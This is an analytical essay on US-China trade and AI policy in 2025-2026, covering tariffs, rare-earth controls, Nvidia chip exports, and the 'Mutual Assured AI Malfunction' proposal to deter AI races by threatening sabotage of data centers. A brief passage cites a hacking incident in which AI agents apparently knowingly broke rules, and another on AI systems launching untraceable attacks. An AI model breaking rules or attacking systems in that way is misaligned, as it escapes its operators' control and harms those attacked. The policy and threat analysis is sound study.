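By early March 2025 Trump had added a 20% tariff to Chinese goods, citing China's part in the fentanyl trade. On April 2 he announced "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every country, with an extra 34% for China, and China answered with 34% of its own. Within a week he had raised the extra tariff to 84% and then to 125%, and China matched each increase. The Qatar Tribune reported that the American rate came to 145% with the fentanyl tariff included, against 125% on the Chinese side. An importer then owed $1,450 in duty on a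 $1,000 shipment, so many companies stopped ordering.

On April 9, Trump raised the China rate to 125% and suspended the higher rates for other countries for 90 days. American share prices had fallen by about 12% in four trading days, and investors were also selling US government bonds. Bessent had been urging him to give investors a clearer idea of his intentions, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2025). Officials had variously described the tariffs as a way to raise money, as leverage in negotiations and as permanent. The pause gave Beijing a rough idea of how much market trouble Washington would tolerate.

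American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva a month later. The White House (2025) reported in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win for the United States* that each side would cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points and keep 10%, with 24 points suspended for 90 days. The fentanyl tariff stayed in place, so the new American duties still added up to 30%. Apart from a promise of more talks, each side mainly got the other to back down too.

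### The argument for "strategic uncertainty"

In late April, with the 145% rate still in force, Bessent told ABC that tariff uncertainty is known in game theory as "strategic uncertainty", and that a negotiator does not tell the other side "where you're going to end up". He added that with too much certainty, other countries "would play us in the negotiations" (Ma 2025, *Scott Bessent says tariff uncertainty is a tactic*). When a congressman asked him about small businesses hit by the tariffs, he answered that "strategic uncertainty is part of negotiation" (NOTUS, *Scott Bessent Pushes 'Strategic Uncertainty' to Defend Trump Tariffs*).

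In itself, hiding the smallest concession one would accept is ordinary bargaining. Suppose Washington would settle for a concession worth 10 and the other country would concede up to 30. If the other country knows Washington's minimum, it offers 10. If it thinks Washington might hold out for anything between 10 and 30, it may offer 20 to be reasonably safe. Washington therefore gains by hiding its minimum, and Schelling would not have objected to the tactic.

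But negotiators can hide the minimum they would accept without changing the tariff rate three times in a week. Like madman behavior, those changes make the leader's promises less credible. If the country in the example thinks there is a 50% chance of new tariffs whatever it signs, an agreement that would have been worth 30 is now worth about 15, so the country will offer less.

The first results were poor. Nearly two weeks after the April announcement, no country had signed an agreement, and Pringle (2025) reported that uncertainty was making important allies hesitate. The state newspaper China Daily, which had its own reasons to criticize the policy, called it a "perilous gamble" in *White House playing a mug's game with its pompous 'strategic uncertainty'* (2025), but the uncertainty was also a problem for allies who wanted to settle.

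The strategy worked better over the following months with countries that depend on the United States. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States without retaliating. Japan accepted the same rate and committed to invest $550 billion there. Both rely on American military protection, and neither used any lever that could have stopped American factories. China used one, and got far better terms than it would have by giving way in April. This suggests that the European Union and Japan conceded mostly because they depend on the United States, and that uncertainty added some pressure.

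### Magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets in car motors, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump's tariff announcement, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them, and it issued the licences slowly. In May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

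Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Geneva deal and restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics makers buy from the United States. In June the two sides agreed in London to ease their restrictions.

A trade war does damage from the first day, so a government shows its resolve mainly by how long it holds out. Suppose each side would accept losses of up to 12 units to avoid giving in. If the tariffs cost the United States 2 units a month and China 3, the United States can last six months and China four, so China should give in first. If a magnet shortage then raises the American cost to 6 units a month, the United States can last only two months and should give in first. The figures are invented, but they show how disrupting a small trade (the United States buys very little rare earth by value) can matter more than disrupting a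 very large one.

The dispute escalated again that autumn. On September 29 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on its blacklists, which immediately brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 Beijing announced that from December it would require a licence even for foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff and a ban on software exports. The Nightly, in *Trump cuts fentanyl tariffs on China to 10 per cent*, describes this as the year's latest escalation. American shares fell 2.7% in a day, much less than in April. Investors had by then seen Trump withdraw several threats, much as Western officials had grown used to Putin's threats.

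Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a one-year truce. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington dropped the 100% tariff. The other terms come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China* (2025).

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Suspends its retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 | Cuts the fentanyl tariff by 10 points; keeps the higher reciprocal rate suspended |
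| Export controls | Suspends the October rare-earth rules; grants general licences for several minerals | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries |
| Shipping | Lifts its retaliatory measures | Suspends its port fees on Chinese ships |
| Purchases | At least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028 | None |

Much of what each side gave up was less than two months old. The soybean pledge was a smaller American gain than it appears, because China bought nearly 27 million tonnes in 2024 without one. The main real change was that China promised to stop chemicals for making fentanyl from reaching North America, and the United States cut the tariff in exchange.

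The White House also claimed that the general licences meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Half a year later, after Trump's visit to Beijing, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026) still listed shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium that China would "address". According to ABC News, the White House's September 2026 statement on Xi's return visit referred to returning shipments to "appropriate levels". The licensing system gives Beijing its own form of strategic uncertainty, because officials can slow deliveries without announcing anything and a buyer cannot easily tell a punishment from a backlog.

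The trade figures show no clear winner. American imports of Chinese goods fell by about 30% in 2025, to $308 billion, but Chinese exporters found other customers, and China's global trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion.

### The courts remove a tariff power

Trump had imposed the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions in an emergency. Two lower courts ruled against him in 2025, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. The same day, he turned to another law, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days.

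The ruling weakened Washington's half of the truce because the 24 percentage points it had agreed to suspend were an IEEPA tariff that it could no longer impose. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China's tariff commission said that Washington intended to replace the invalid tariffs with others under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, and that China would adjust its own measures accordingly. China kept its 10% tariff in force and its mineral waivers temporary.

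Section 301 requires an investigation and public comment, so tariffs under it take months, whereas in April 2025 Trump raised the rate on China by 91 percentage points in a week. Judges have therefore done more than any negotiator to make American tariffs predictable, and they didn't need the president's consent. The government can still change export controls as quickly as before. The Commerce Department issued both of its 2026 chip rules without prior notice or public comment, so a White House that wants to surprise Beijing now has more reason to use chip controls.

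### A truce that keeps expiring

The Geneva truce and its August 2025 extension each lasted 90 days, and the Busan truce lasted a year. In September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension, to January 10, 2027, to see whether the two sides could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was on track with its soybean purchases but behind on other farm goods.

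Chinese officials called the extension helpful and welcomed the stable environment in The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China's tariff commission used similar words in Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). But the extension lasts only two months. If production and shipping each take a few weeks, an importer who orders goods in December cannot know what duty they will pay on arrival.

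Unlike the 1972 naval agreement, the trade truce ends unless both governments act to extend it, and each new deadline gives the more patient side another chance to ask for something. The Americans have had the more pressing deadlines, although Washington may see the arrangement as an advantage, as the original case for strategic uncertainty implies. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that a farm deal would help Trump in agricultural states.

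Trump and Xi were cordial in Shenzhen but settled little on trade. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. The two governments have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way, through a Board of Trade that held its first meeting by video on November 13, but they have not finished the list. They have left the decision on the truce to a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Washington has extended the pause on its subsidiaries rule, according to a notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

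### What the uncertainty cost

Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve measure trade policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mention both trade policy and uncertainty. In the spring of 2025 their index rose far above its peak in the trade war of 2018–2019. They had estimated that the smaller rise in 2018 reduced American business investment by roughly 1% to 2%.

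They attribute the drop mainly to companies waiting. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn 130 if the tariff on competing imports stays, or 80 if it goes. With even odds, the factory earns 105 on average, so building now is worth 5. But a company that waits a year to find out will build only if the tariff stays, which gives it a 50% chance of a profit of 30. Even after a 10% discount for the delay, waiting is worth about 13.6. If the tariff were certain to stay, the company would build at once and make 30.

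The administration wanted tariffs to bring factories home and to serve as leverage in negotiations, but these aims conflict. Tariffs give Washington leverage only if it might remove them, and a company will not build a factory that depends on a tariff Washington might remove. Spending on factory construction fell in 2025, which is consistent with this conflict but does not prove it. The fall was partly due to the end of a building boom set off by President Biden's subsidies, and total business investment rose, mostly because of spending on AI data centers.

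Consumers paid for part of the tariffs. Alberto Cavallo of Harvard and two colleagues, who track prices at large American retailers, estimated that the tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to inflation by September 2025. Uncertainty about the tariffs, by contrast, probably delayed some price increases, because shops that expect a tariff to disappear may hold their prices for a while, and others had stocked up in advance.

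### Turbulence income on Wall Street

Some companies profited from the confusion. A market-making firm buys shares for slightly less than it sells them for. If it earns 1 cent a share on a million shares, it makes $10,000. If the gap widens to 2 cents and trading doubles on a volatile day, it makes $40,000, whether prices rise or fall. Banks' results for the first half of 2025 include a good deal of this turbulence income.

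| Revenue from trading shares | January–March 2025 | Change on a year earlier | April–June 2025 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $3.8 billion | +48% | $3.2 billion | +15% |
| Goldman Sachs | $4.2 billion | +27% | $4.3 billion | +36% |
| Morgan Stanley | $4.1 billion | +45% | $3.7 billion | +23% |

Jane Street, a private trading firm, took in $10.1 billion across all its markets between April and June, more than any of the big banks. Not all of this came from tariffs. The first quarter ended before the April 2 announcement, although tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China and doubts about the high prices of AI shares had already unsettled markets.

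There is little sign that the banks wanted the tariffs. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned shareholders in April 2025 that they would probably raise prices and slow growth. Goldman's fees from advising on mergers and raising capital fell 8% in the first quarter as clients put off decisions. A bank that earns from both trading and lending has more mixed interests than a firm that only trades. Lobbyists also gain, because an exemption is worth more when the rules are uncertain. People who profit from turbulence have less reason than a toy importer to spend money and effort on ending it, even if they didn't cause it.

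### The H20: banned, allowed and then unwanted

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, which stopped the sales. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, lost another $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next. Its total revenue still rose from $44 billion in the quarter of the ban to $57 billion two quarters later, because customers elsewhere were buying everything it could make.

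In July, after the London talks, the administration said it would grant licences after all. Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied its return to the magnet deal. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these H20 sales. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

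By then Beijing was no longer keen on the H20. At the end of July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "back doors" that would let Americans track or disable it. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and later told data centers with state funding to use only domestic chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October, which was very little for Nvidia. The main Chinese suppliers were Huawei and a smaller company, Cambricon, whose revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

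If Lutnick's account of the magnet deal is right, the ban did gain Washington something. But it also gave Chinese officials a good argument for domestic chips, since a buyer who depends on Nvidia can suddenly lose its supplier. China's rare-earth controls have likewise given the United States a reason to develop its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. Such levers weaken as the target finds other suppliers, but slowly enough that a government seeking quick results may use them anyway.

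### The H200 and the November 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's index of processing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the conditions in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now judges each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia may ship to China at most half as many of the chips as it has sold to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must also list any remote users in China and several other countries.

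The bureau said it aimed to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, also argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In other words, Chinese developers who keep writing software for American chips will have less reason to build up Huawei.

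Chinese companies could also buy or rent chips in other countries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, which left a loophole for Chinese firms' foreign branches. The department closed it about a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, by which time nobody could say how many chips had been shipped. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

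The rule of November 16, 2026, restricts exports to data centers that rent "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that sellers must check who ultimately owns their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because Lutnick judged that chips were more likely than usual to leak from those countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

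The rule came out three days before the summit, and American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported. A scandal at Nvidia explains the timing more simply than an attempt to gain a bargaining lever. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his private relationships, including one with a woman at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. American investigators had been looking into whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule to the alarm that followed. If the rule were a lever, one would also expect Washington to have publicly offered to withdraw it in Shenzhen, but it did not. Bessent said afterward that the right restrictions were being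 put in place, including on remote access.

Bessent had clashed with Lutnick over chips in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he plays down the clash and says the H200 remains the best chip China can buy, after Trump took a "very firm line". He also reports "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", who he says want to build their own chips but are "probably many years behind".

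### Can a bargaining lever also protect anyone?

Security hawks in Congress, among them John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, want to keep the controls whatever Beijing offers. They think that computing power is the main thing holding back Chinese AI, and that the Chinese military will be able to use any chip that Chinese companies buy. Some AI companies agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia under Huang argued that the controls had failed, lost it a market where it once had nearly all the sales, and created its Chinese competitors. China's government says that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold China back, but its officials now discourage purchases of the chips that Washington allows.

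A country can use a security measure as a bargaining lever only if it is willing to give up the protection the measure provides. Suppose that selling China a year's worth of chips does 30 units of harm to American security, and that China offers a mineral concession worth 40. Washington should sell if it expects China to deliver in full. But the chips will work for years, while Beijing can slow its mineral licences the following month. If Washington expects to receive only half the concession, it gains 20 and loses 30. Shortages persisted for at least ten months after the Busan deal, which suggests that such a discount is realistic.

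Two American allies, the Netherlands and Japan, restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, partly because Washington asked them to, and lose sales as a result. A 15% or 25% fee on American chips sold to China also makes it harder for Washington to tell them that their restrictions are about security.

The limit on the chips Washington uses as a bargaining lever rose from the H20 to the H200 in about four months. The bureau wrote the January rule around chips already on sale in the United States, so a later president could raise the limit again under the same policy. This weakens a possible defense of the policy, that Washington uses only second-tier chips as a lever. Nvidia's best chips have stayed off limits throughout, and Trump discussed allowing one version of them but did not go ahead.

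The United States might also offer China better access to chips in a safety agreement, in return for, say, Chinese limits on testing dangerous AI systems. The two countries' leaders have discussed AI at the same summits as trade, so they have an opportunity to negotiate such a deal. But Beijing currently shows little interest in the H200. It would probably care more about the newest chips and about renting computing power abroad, the two things hawks most want to deny it.

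Using chips as bargaining levers also makes verification harder. Governments that limit AI development would need some way to see who is using large amounts of computing power. The January rule's lists of remote users do this crudely, and they go only to Washington. Chips that could report their location would work better, and members of Congress have proposed requiring them. But Chinese regulators cited proposals for location tracking when they summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors. Beijing has good reason to distrust a monitoring device from a government that uses the same chips to win concessions on magnets.

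If Washington did trade chips for commitments, it could solve the problem that delivered chips can't be taken back by releasing them in batches and stopping if China broke its word. Chinese buyers would want protection against losing their supply even if China kept its word. A company that planned a data center around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply in April, regained it in July, and been told by its own government in August to buy something else.

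## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Chip controls slow a rival's AI by restricting what it can buy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes a harsher method, in which governments threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

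"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking AI dominance, already exists because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and rival governments have strong reasons to do it. It also argues that governments should preserve this situation and agree on rules that keep an attack on a data center from growing into a war. That would be an unusual risk-reduction agreement, since each side would have to leave its own AI projects open to attack.

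### Why a government might attack

The argument starts with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Everyone is in danger if the rival loses control of the AI, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to invent weapons that nobody else can match. Some, such as a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, would let it subdue other countries without touching their nuclear forces. Others, such as a way to find every missile submarine, could upset the nuclear balance. The government expects to lose in both cases, so it has a reason to stop the project.

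Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the leader started a recursion at that tenfold pace six months before its rival, it would make about five years of progress before the rival began.

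Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would turn into domination, because progress may stay steady enough for rivals to keep up, China could probably steal an American model, and well-protected nuclear forces could survive an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very capable AI would not give a country a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons.

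A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, agreed that governments would have less reason to attack if both were confident that the gap would stay small. But governments have to decide whether to attack before they know how large the gap will become. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, points out in Kreps and colleagues' volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to disarm his country may still order an attack.

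### The ladder and the rules meant to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating actions against a rival's AI project, starting with spying on its developers. The next step is covert sabotage, which slows the project and may pass for a technical failure, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Physical strikes on those facilities come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would probably not need them. The last step is for a government to attack or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

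The proposed rules are meant to keep a conflict from escalating. Governments would explain to each other in advance the steps by which a conflict could escalate, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied. Controls on chips would keep terrorists and rogue states out of the contest.

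The least intuitive rule is that neither side should fortify its data centers. It copies the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The paper estimates that a giant data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It warns that even rumors of such a project would alarm a rival. It also presents the standoff as temporary, a way to hold off a reckless race until governments can verify what is happening in each other's AI projects.

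### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike before the rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. In their view, MAIM does not need retaliation, or even proof of who attacked, because the fear of losing a project can deter by itself.

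| | Nuclear attack | Bid for dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the trigger | Sensors detect incoming missiles | Dangerous research can look like ordinary commercial work |
| Speed | Minutes, with forces ready to respond | Days to years, depending on the forecast |
| Certainty of effect | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| Ability to rebuild or hide | Hidden weapons make deterrence steadier | Hidden or rebuilt projects make it weaker |

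David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The red line must cover every route to the forbidden act, and the threatening government must be able to monitor and explain it. That government must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must be larger than the gain from crossing the line, and the target must weigh losses against gains. Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is the red line.

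Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved. A developer can approach that point gradually, handing over a little more of the work each month without ever taking a step that would justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be here, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. It is also hard for a rival to judge from outside how much of the work humans still do.

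Counting chips and data centers is an imperfect way to track a rival's AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors' models. A government that watches only hardware could miss the next such advance. It could also sabotage a harmless cloud service expansion because it mistook the stockpile of chips for a secret project.

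Inspections would reduce these errors. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of attack gives governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it needs inspectors to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each side learns by spying and grow into formal verification. That is plausible if spying is good enough at the start, which Arnold disputes.

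The time available is just as uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, but Abecassis takes seriously forecasts of days or weeks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points out that MAIM needs progress slow enough for the rival to notice in time but not too slow, since otherwise the leader may never gain an advantage worth attacking over.

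As for certainty of effect, the MIRI essay argues that most sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can restart from an earlier version of their work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other and both kept going, only more slowly, though he admits the sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects depend on enormous, easily found data centers and fragile chip supply chains, and that most companies guard their secrets poorly.

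How long a delay a country needs from sabotage depends on its own AI program. A country six months behind could catch up if sabotage held the leader back by six months while its own program continued. A country with no serious AI program would only postpone the leader's progress, so it would have to keep attacking or stop the leader permanently. This may be why several authors worry more about Russia than about China.

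MAIM and nuclear deterrence differ most in the effect of being able to hide or rebuild. Submarines that nobody can find make nuclear war less likely, because a country that is sure it can retaliate need not fire early. But MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, which disappears if a rival's AI project cannot be found or damaged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks), warn that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

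### Would losing a project deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's critique of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a problem with the threat. A government loses its project whether it stops out of fear or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Whether a threat of sabotage deters a government from racing to build superintelligence depends on what the sabotage would destroy. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the government, ordinary AI is worth 20, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping an attempt to build superintelligence. If the attack leaves ordinary AI services running, racing is worth 28 on average (10% of 100 plus 90% of 20), which is more than the 20 the government gets by holding back. If the attack also takes down ordinary services, racing is worth only 10 on average, so the threat gives the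 government a reason to hold back.

A threat of sabotage deters best when it endangers something a government can keep by being cautious. That requires attacks broad enough to do lasting damage and a red line clear enough that ordinary AI projects are safe from attack. Abecassis warns that broader attacks shift MAIM from blocking a project to punishing a country, which is more likely to start a war.

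Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every bid. A government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, the government might choose safer ones. If it ignored several rounds of milder sabotage, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. These effects might slow a race without ending it.

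High stakes also weaken the threat by raising each government's critical risk, since both the gains from winning and the harm from yielding could be enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat as worse.

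The government making the threat also has reason to fear the consequences of carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China could not treat even a cyberattack on an American AI project as a minor step. Missile strikes on data centers would be far outside current norms, while training AI is a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

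In December 2025 Delaney estimated the probability of each step needed for MAIM to work. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as proposed.

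The other 75% covers three outcomes. He estimates a 30% chance that China is not alarmed enough, a 28% chance that it is alarmed but does not do enough damage, and a 17% chance that it sabotages American AI and Washington refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply that a dangerous confrontation is about two thirds as likely as success.

### A red line that nobody can find

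Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend combining some clear lines, some ambiguity and constant communication.

If Beijing merely declines to say what it would do, Washington may take the threat for a bluff, as Schelling warned. But both governments could lose control of events. Spies might misread a project, a limited cyberattack might spread further than its planners intended, or an American company might automate its research without a decision from Washington. The last case fits Pauly and McDermott's category of losing control over other people. Vague thresholds then turn MAIM into a threat that leaves something to chance, because each step toward superintelligence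 carries some risk of a conflict that neither side has chosen. Rehman and colleagues fear that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A vague red line is in one respect worse than the threat in Schelling's rowing boat example. The companion in the boat knows that rowing will end the danger, but a government facing a vague red line cannot be sure that it has slowed its AI project enough. As with a leader who seems mad in general, giving in does little to make the government safer if the danger may continue anyway.

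Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if warnings fail, early and mild attacks can show a rival where the red line is. This works only if the victim notices the attack and understands the reason for it. Secret sabotage can slow a project without revealing who did it, but owners who don't know why their project failed learn nothing about a foreign government's limits, much as Moscow learned little about Vietnam from Nixon's unexplained alert in 1969.

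Secrecy also makes it hard to tell an attack from an accident. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI systems might carry out attacks that nobody can trace to an operator. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules. If one country's AI system got into another country's AI project by accident, the victim might mistake the intrusion for sabotage and respond in kind.

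### Who gains from the vagueness

A simplified example shows when a vague red line helps the lagging country. There are ten stages on the way to superintelligence, and the leader has reached stage 4. The leader gains 10 from each further stage and would lose 200 if an attack grew into a conflict. The lagging country can announce that it will attack when the leader reaches stage 8, or it can leave the leader to guess. If it has to guess, the leader thinks the line is equally likely to be at any stage from 5 to 10.

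| What the leader thinks of the threat | Clear line at stage 8 | Line somewhere from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly real | Stops at 7 | Stops at 4 |
| 20% likely to be real | Stops at 7 | Goes on to 10 |

A leader who is sure the threat is real will stop before stage 5 when the line is vague, because a one-in-six chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of about 33, for a gain of 10. The laggard therefore gets three more stages of restraint than it would by announcing the line. But a leader who thinks the threat is 20% likely to be real sees a risk of only about 3% or 4% at each stage. That is an expected loss of 7 or 8 against a gain of 10, so the leader keeps going. If the threat is real, there will be a conflict. A clear line would have stopped this leader, because the whole 20% risk would have come at stage 8, for an expected loss of 40 against at most 30 more in gains.

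The laggard therefore gains from vagueness when the leader already fears the laggard, and loses badly when the leader does not. The laggard cannot easily know which case it is in. Russia's warnings over Ukraine came to fit the second case as Western governments got used to them. A skeptical enough leader would cross the clear line too, which in the example happens when the leader sees a 10% chance that the threat is real.

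A leader who doubts that sabotage would work can also gain from being vague. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy opposed to MAIM, in which Washington would harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack, and make it hard for rivals to judge how far American AI had come or where to strike. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also make false alarms more likely, since a rival with poor information has to guess more.

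When a country that is behind in AI threatens to sabotage the leader, its motives are hard to judge. It may fear an uncontrolled AI, or it may be using safety as a pretext to hold the leader back while it catches up. One test is whether it also limits its own program. Delaney thinks that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but that if China were afraid enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own work. Offering to accept equal limits would therefore make it more believable that a threat of sabotage was meant as a safety measure. Stronger versions of this idea combine the threat with a joint AI project.

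### Acting before it is too late

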